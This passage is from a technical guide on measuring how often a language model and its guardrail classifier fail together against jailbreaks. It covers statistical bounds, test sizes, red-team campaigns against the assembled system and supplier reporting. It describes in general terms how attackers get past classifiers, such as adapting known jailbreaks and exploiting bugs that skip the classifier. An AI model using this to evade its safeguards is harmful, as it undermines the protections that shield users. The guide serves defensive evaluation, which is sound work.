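In the running example, with a doubt of 10% and 200 attacks without a joint failure, the worst *z* is about 0.9% and the expected rate falls from 0.86% to 0.42%. Littlewood and Povyakalo warn that only this average is conservative. The worst-case distribution that produces it assigns no probability to rates above *z*, which many assessors would find too optimistic.

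They think the method is most useful to regulators and others who review safety claims. A reviewer can calculate how small the doubt would have to be for a claim to hold, then ask for evidence that it is that small. If the company proposed to launch based on the 0.4% figure, its customers could ask why it is at least 87% sure that the model and the classifier don't tend to fail together.

### A capped correlation or a beta factor

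The last approach is to assume a maximum for the dependence. If the integrator assumes that the failure correlation φ is at most 0.3, for example, the earlier identity limits the joint failure rate to about 2.2%. Engineers who analyse common-cause failures more often use the β-factor, the chance that when one channel fails, a common cause has made the other fail too. Multiplying β by one channel's failure rate gives a joint rate, which is 1.6% for β = 0.2 and the jailbreak rate of 8%.

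That calculation is ambiguous if the two layers have different failure rates. Multiplying 0.2 by the classifier's 5% would give 1%. The choice makes no difference for two identical pumps, but here the integrator has to state which layer's failure rate is multiplied by β. If it is the generator's, and β counts all joint failures whatever their cause, then β is the conditional miss rate, and the formula is the exact rule with a guessed value instead of a measured one.

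Many industries make such guesses. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, describe how assessors limit what a manufacturer can claim for a redundant system, for example by setting a minimum for the conditional probability of a second failure. They call these limits "rules of thumb" that an industry accepts as cautious enough, perhaps without a solid scientific basis. There is less experience to support such a consensus for software, and even less for guardrail classifiers. Researchers have also found no simple way to set an upper bound on the correlation between software failures.

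A correlation cap taken from another system isn't reliable. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs without the guard when their genetic search produced the attacks, but only 0.03 to 0.33 for the same pairs around the same model when a language model wrote them. An integrator that had seen only the lower figures might have chosen a cap of 0.35, which every one of these pairs would have exceeded under the genetic search. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that a correlation describes a particular combination of safeguards, attacker and model, and that a figure quoted without all three doesn't transfer.

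Another problem with the easier test that Yang rejected is that one pair of judges could not have failed it, however dependent their misses were. The test's limit of 0.30 on φ came from the lowest correlation in an earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's study. The two judges that passed despite their related misses were GPT-5.5, with 8 misses, and Claude Sonnet, with 95. With those counts, φ can't be higher than about 0.27, even if Claude Sonnet also missed all 8 of the cases that GPT-5.5 missed.

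A β-factor measured on an older classifier may also be too low for its more accurate successor, for the reason Littlewood gave about hardware.

To justify a cap for this pair, the company would need to test both components on the same representative attacks, and that test would give *x* directly. Without such a test, the formulas are more useful in reverse. The company can calculate how much dependence would exceed its 1% limit (a φ above 0.10, or a conditional miss rate above 12.5%) and then consider whether it has any evidence against that much dependence. In the running example, it has no such evidence.

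### The methods compared

The examples all use overall rates of 8% and 5%, but they differ in how difficulty varies between requests, so a lower figure doesn't mean a better method.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption about dependence | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence-free bound | The two overall rates | None | 5% |
| Rates by stratum | Both rates in every stratum, and the mix of attacks | None | 1.5% with role-play and paraphrases; 5% with ordinary and hard requests |
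| Pairwise joint rate | Joint miss rate of two classifiers, here 1.2% | None | 1.2% for all three layers |
| Difficulty ceiling | Highest chance that any request jailbreaks the generator, here 62% | Independence on each request | 3.1% |
| Ceiling with exceptions | The same, and the share of requests above the ceiling, here 1% | Independence on each request | 3.5% |
| "Not worse than independence" | An assessor's doubt, here 10% | The doubt is realistic | 0.86%, as an expected value |
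| Capped correlation | A cap on φ, here 0.3 | The true φ is no higher | 2.2% |
| β-factor | A value for β, here 0.2 of the generator's failures | The true share is no higher | 1.6% |

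## Measuring joint failures and stating the combined claim

The company can estimate *x* cheaply by running the classifier on the attack prompts that have already defeated this generator. The generator's supplier has 40 of them, with the harmful answers. If the classifier misses 12 of the 40, the joint failure rate is

40/500 × 12/40 = 12/500 = 2.4%

This is six times the 0.4% that the product rule gives.

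Forty prompts are enough to stop the launch here. For 12 joint failures in 500, the exact binomial method gives a 95% lower limit of about 1.4%, which is above the company's 1% limit. Even 5 joint failures would be some evidence against independence. If the failures were independent, the classifier would miss about 2 of the 40 prompts, and it would miss 5 or more only about 4% of the time.

Some precautions make the result more reliable:

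- Use the stored answers. A classifier that reads answers has to get the same ones that the grader called harmful, and the generator may answer differently the next time. Turning off its randomness doesn't fully solve this. When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts through their safeguards again with the randomness off, 6.3% of the responses changed, because near-ties between words depended on which prompts the computer processed together.
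- Have a person read the answers to the prompts that the classifier missed. If 4 of the 12 turn out to be harmless, the joint failure rate falls to 1.6%.
- Make sure that the classifier's supplier didn't train on these prompts. When Cunningham and colleagues scored classifiers on past attacks, they used only attacks by people whose work had never gone into the training data.

The test can also start from the classifier's misses. If the supplier has a list of the 25 prompts the classifier missed, the company can send those to the generator and count the harmful answers. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) made a similar comparison for prompt-injection detectors. It ran the attacks on two small Qwen models and matched the successful ones with the detectors' misses. It also ran the same documents without the attacks, to subtract cases where the model would have behaved the same way anyway.

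A supplier may already have the conditional miss rate under another name. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), for example, reports a "detection rate" calculated only over successful jailbreaks. A detection rate of 70% by that definition is a conditional miss rate of 30%.

A good result is less conclusive than a bad one, because whoever found the 40 prompts was attacking the generator alone and had no reason to disguise them from a classifier. If the classifier catches all 40, the company should run a larger test and then one in which the attacker faces both components.

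### How many prompts a claim needs

If every trial in a test succeeds, the number of trials needed for a claim is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence level and R is the success rate to be shown. Jose (2023) describes this formula as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in quality control. With both values at 95%, the answer is 59. So if the classifier catches 59 successful jailbreaks out of 59, the company can state with 95% confidence that its conditional miss rate is below 5%. Nuclear engineers use the same number, as *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) explains.

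At a jailbreak rate of 8%, producing 59 jailbreaks takes about 740 attack prompts. Testing the whole system for a joint failure rate below 0.4% takes about 750 prompts with no joint failure. The numbers nearly match because both tests amount to the same experiment, in which about 740 prompts produce 59 harmful answers and the classifier catches them all. The conditional test needs fewer classifier runs, but it needs fewer new attack prompts only if the supplier already has 59 jailbreaks from a representative test.

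If a large test produces no failures, the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the failure rate at about 3 divided by the number of trials. Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

The company only needs to show a rate below 1%, which takes 299 prompts with no joint failure. But a pair that is good enough can easily fail such a strict test. This table shows how the test changes if the company allows some joint failures:

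| Joint failures allowed | Prompts to show a rate below 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.4% | Prompts to show a rate below 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30% | 748 |
| 1 | 473 | 44% | 1,185 |
| 2 | 628 | 54% | 1,572 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 75% | 2,626 |

So even if the product rule were exactly right, the pair would fail the 299-prompt test 70% of the time. With about a thousand prompts, it would fail about 25% of the time.

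The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it instead tests 299 prompts and passes the pair if there are no joint failures, but continues to 473 if there is one and passes the pair if there are no more. A pair with a true joint failure rate of 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Detecting rare failures takes far larger tests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would still produce no harmful output in 59% of tests with 520 prompts. Reducing that share to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts. Kaur adds that ruling out a rate is easier than showing an improvement. It takes 458 prompts with no failures to make a rate of 0.5% ten times more plausible, relative to 1%, than it was before the test, and 915 to make it a hundred times more plausible.

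### Prompts that come from one attack

Like the earlier confidence limits, these sample sizes assume independent draws. But many test sets combine a few dozen attack templates with many requests, and prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together.

Kaur uses a standard correction called the *design effect*:

effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a template. Suppose the company runs 750 prompts, made from 75 templates with 10 prompts each, and gets no joint failure:

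| ρ | Effective number of prompts | 95% upper limit on the joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 395 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 136 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 75 | 3.9% |

With a ρ of only 0.1, the limit almost doubles. Kaur cautions that using an effective sample size in the exact binomial method is only an approximation, and recommends modeling the clusters directly.

Repeating an attack on the same request has a similar effect. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the harmful behaviour requested explained 69% of the variance in attack success. If we use the correlation of 0.62 between their runs against the undefended model as ρ, three runs on each of 100 behaviours give about as much information as 134 independent attempts, not 300.

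If a test does produce joint failures, the company can account for clustering by treating each cluster as a unit. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on the memory of AI agents, computes its intervals by resampling whole cases 10,000 times, because each case supplies several questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for a clustered standard error. The formula treats each cluster as a single observation if the outcomes within it are perfectly correlated, and it gives the ordinary standard error if they are uncorrelated.

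Neither method helps after a test with no joint failures. Every resample would also contain none, so the interval would have zero width. The company also couldn't estimate ρ from the same data, so it would have to use an estimate from the generator's jailbreaks or assume a cautious value. When Bowyer and colleagues compared methods on clustered questions, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave intervals of the right width at every sample size. The better remedy is to collect more distinct attacks, because ten more templates help more than a hundred new requests in the old ones.

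### Testing the assembled system

Separate tests have mostly overestimated the protection that connected safeguards provide, so the company also needs to attack the application with the versions, thresholds, system prompt and safeguard order that users will get. Alotaibi and Ahmed regard the same components in a different order as a different system, because a safeguard that changes the prompt affects everything after it.

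The test should also go through the real interface. Cunningham and colleagues found in their tests that infrastructure bugs can work as jailbreaks. For example, if the application skips the classifier whenever a request times out, testing the classifier alone would not reveal the problem.

The attacker should know about both components and be free to adapt prompts to them. A practical way to begin is to modify each of the 40 known jailbreaks until it gets past the classifier or the budget runs out. Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic search ranked blocked prompts below any that got through but still used them to create new ones, because discarding them would have left too little variety and made the attacker look weaker than it was.

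A test that uses only one attack template can miss prompts that other templates would jailbreak. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three templates on the small model Mistral-7B. After three rounds of refinement, the best template jailbroke 69% of prompts, but the share jailbroken by at least one of the three was 19 percentage points higher. After two rounds, the difference was 28 points.

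The test also needs an arm without safeguards, in which the same attacker gets the same budget against an unprotected model. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the application means very little. Kaur calls this a positive control and explains its value with a likelihood ratio. Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then changes the odds that the system is unsafe by

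(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, the factor is only 0.1/0.15, or 2/3. Such a campaign is a poor test despite its high success rate, because it defeats most systems whether or not they are acceptable. Five failed campaigns of this kind are weaker evidence than one of the first kind.

The natural way to measure what the classifier adds is to compare the full system with the generator alone. But if the generator refuses nearly everything, the company also needs to try the attack on a weaker model to check that the attack can work.

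Alotaibi and Ahmed's third run showed that several runs are necessary. They pooled their runs into a single test, and they warn that testing each of three runs for significance and reporting the best result roughly triples the false-positive rate.

Grading can change the result as much as the attack does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) tested an attack that only repeated unchanged requests several times. The attack's measured success rate was 100% when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and 42% in an informal manual review. Results can also vary when the same grader is used again. In 4.7% of repeated gradings, Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader changed its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded, so they used majority grades.

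Finally, the company should send harmless requests, preferably from its own customers, through the same system. Anthropic tested its production classifiers in a *shadow deployment*, where they scored real traffic without blocking anything. In December 2025 they flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. This method can measure very low flag rates, but the company would also have to count the generator's own refusals.

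### Vulnerabilities per thousand queries

Cunningham and colleagues ran some of the largest published attacks on complete systems. They paid people up to $35,000 to find a *universal jailbreak*, a strategy that works across many requests, for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set eight target questions for each system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave.

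| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. None of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

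It would be a serious mistake to read the last column as joint failure rates. The production system's figure is 0.0005%, about 2,000 times lower than the company's 1% limit, but it measures something else:

- The numerator counts attack strategies, not harmful answers. One strategy could produce any number of harmful answers after launch, while an attack that answered five of the eight questions counts as zero.
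- The denominator counts everything that the attackers sent, including early drafts and small variations on a failed idea. It leaves out users for whom the classifiers refused 5% or fewer of their queries, since they might not have been attacking at all. An attacker who sends more failed drafts before the same success makes the system look safer.
- The queries aren't separate trials, because attackers learn from each one.

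The rates are also imprecise. If we treat vulnerabilities as random events, finding one in 198,000 queries gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand queries, which includes the rates of all four systems. The target questions and rewards changed between tests. Expert attackers outside the reward program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

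The hours are easier to interpret than the queries because they indicate how much work an attack takes, but neither is a failure rate. Kaur, like *Cortex*, counts a whole adaptive attack as one trial. A second trial must start over with a different person or random seed and no information from the first.

By that standard, showing that fewer than 5% of 30-hour campaigns would succeed takes 59 separate campaigns without a success, or 1,770 hours. That is slightly more than the whole test of the production system took. Most integrators can't do this much testing, so they will have to rely more on automated attacks and state the attacker's budget with the result.

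### What to ask suppliers for

The most useful thing a supplier can provide is a list of its outcomes on each prompt in a test set that the other supplier also used. Such lists are feasible, since Yang published every gate's verdicts along with records of which model version produced them. If both suppliers provide a list, the integrator can compute *x* as well as the rates by stratum and anything else it needs.

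If they won't, the integrator should ask for the counts in all four cells of the table. With *x* = 12, the generator and classifier both failed on 12 prompts, only the generator failed on 28, only the classifier failed on 13, and neither failed on 447.

All four counts are useful even if only the first matters. Littlewood and colleagues compared estimates made from system failures alone with estimates that also used each channel's failures. In one example, a two-channel system had no joint failures in 10,000 tests. That result alone gave a 95% probability that the joint failure rate was below 286 per million. If the channels had also failed separately 10 and 5 times, the limit fell to 180 per million, because each of those failures could have been a joint failure and wasn't. In another case, all five of the better channel's failures were joint failures, and the extra information made the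 estimate worse.

To collect these counts in a test of the assembled system, the company should let the classifier record its verdicts without blocking any prompts. If the classifier blocks a prompt, the company won't learn how the generator would have answered it.

The integrator should also request:

- both rates for each stratum, with a shared rule for sorting prompts into strata
- the base model of each component, back to its pretraining run
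- the exact versions, thresholds, system prompts and grader
- the attack method, its budget and the number of attempts per request
- the number of prompts per template, and the number of answers sampled per prompt
- how the supplier counted reviews and answers that the grader declined to grade

Suppliers often leave out such basic details. Kaur reviewed nine documents from leading AI developers and found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. For example, the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, reports problems on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users would experience.

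### Sharing counts without sharing attacks

Suppliers have good reason not to circulate working jailbreaks. Fortunately, the integrator doesn't need the text of the prompts to count joint failures.

The simplest arrangement is for the generator's supplier to run the classifier. If the classifier's weights are public, the generator's supplier can keep the prompts in-house and report only a count, such as 12 missed out of 40. If the classifier is a hosted service, the classifier's supplier will receive the prompts, so the contract should forbid keeping them or training on them. Otherwise the classifier may learn those 40 prompts and pass the next test without improving on any others.

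Alternatively, an outside assessor can hold the prompts and give each one a random number. The assessor then tests both components, or has each supplier test its own component under supervision, and matches the results by number. Kaur recommends that independent bodies keep test sets private and control access to them, partly because developers eventually train on public ones.

Two suppliers who already have overlapping test sets can match their prompts with a *keyed hash*, a code computed from the text and a secret key. The same prompt always gives the same code, but someone without the key can't check guesses against it. An ordinary hash is a poor choice because anyone can compute the codes of public attack prompts and compare them. The suppliers must first agree on details such as spacing, because one extra space produces a different code.

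Lists of outcomes can be sensitive even without any text. If the test set is a public benchmark with numbered prompts, anyone who has the numbers of the 12 prompts that defeated both components can look up working attacks. In that case the assessor should release only the four counts, overall and for a few large strata. The counts give the integrator less flexibility but are enough to calculate the joint failure rate.

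### Wording the claim

The company can now make one of three kinds of claim, depending on the evidence it has. A dependence-free bound needs only the two counts:

> On 500 attack prompts from test set A, with one attempt each, generator G 2.1 and input classifier C 1.4 (threshold 0.50) failed together on at most 25 prompts (5%). For prompts drawn in the same way, we are 95% confident that the joint failure rate is at most 6.9%. This limit holds however the failures of G and C are related. It does not cover attackers who develop new prompts against the application.

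A lower bound that depends on an assumption should include the assumption in the same sentence as the number:

> If the correlation between the failures of G 2.1 and C 1.4 on such prompts is no higher than 0.3, we are 95% confident that both fail on at most 3.2% of them. We have not tested this assumption. Without it, the limit is 6.9%.

The 3.2% comes from putting the 97.5% upper limits of the two rates, 10.7% and 7.3%, into the identity for φ, to allow for sampling error.

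A measured rate should come with its counts:

> G 2.1 and C 1.4 both failed on the same 12 of 500 prompts from test set A (2.4%). For prompts drawn in the same way, we are 95% confident that the joint failure rate is at most 3.9%.

The company should separately report the result of an attack on the assembled system, stating the unit and the attempt limit, as in "harmful answers for 9 of 100 goals, with up to 200 attempts per goal". Averaging this result with the rate on fixed prompts would produce a number that describes neither test.

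"No harmful outputs observed" is incomplete without the upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs. "The safeguards are independent" is best avoided because it is a much stronger claim than "we detected no correlation", and even Yang's 560 actions supported only the weaker claim.

Littlewood and colleagues explain that "95% confident" describes the test, not the system. If the true rate were above the limit, the test would probably have exposed it. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit. In their example, one channel passes 100 tests alone and the complete system passes 50. The standard method gives less confidence in the system than in the channel, even though the system can't be worse. To state an actual probability, the company would need to specify what it believed before the test and defend that choice.

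### What voids a claim

The three claims don't all fail under the same changes:

| Change | Dependence-free bound | Bound assuming φ ≤ 0.3 | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New generator version | Stands | Void | Void |
| New classifier version, or a higher threshold | Void | Void | Void |
| A layer that rewrites prompts before the classifier | Void | Void | Void |
| A layer that rewrites prompts after the classifier | Stands | Void | Void |
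| A different mix of attacks, or a new definition of harm | Void | Void | Void |
| A conditional test in which the classifier misses 12 of 40 | Stands | Void | Replaced by the new result |

The dependence-free bound still holds for a new generator because it uses only the miss rate of an input classifier, which never processes the generator's answers. With an output classifier, the bound would no longer be valid. The assumption fails in the last row because 12 joint failures in 500 correspond to a φ of about 0.34. Lowering the classifier's threshold only makes it block more, so all of these limits still hold, but the measured false refusal rate no longer applies.

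The company may not notice some of these changes. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus and received another in 50 of 112 batches. The substitutions affected 79% of the dangerous actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the collections would partly have meant comparing two models. Yang had planned to base the main analysis on whichever version answered most often, but that would have left only 279 of the 560 actions. A company that lost half of its 500 prompts this way would have too few left to show a joint failure rate below 1%, even if it saw no joint failures.

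Naming a model in a configuration file doesn't prevent this. Yang requested "deepseek-chat", but a model called deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls. The application should therefore log the version that answers each call, and the claim should list the versions it covers, because it doesn't apply to answers from any other version.

Even the right version of a classifier can behave differently under other conditions. Yang ran two tests on what was recorded as the same version of Claude Sonnet, with different instructions and batch sizes. The model raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one test and 76 in the other. An integrator that changes the instructions around a model-based classifier should treat the classifier as a new version.

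After an update, the company can rerun the 40 old jailbreaks within minutes. If more of them get past both components than before, it should withdraw the claim. But a new generator may refuse all 40 and still have weaknesses that nobody has looked for, so the company needs to test the new version with new attacks to renew a measured rate.
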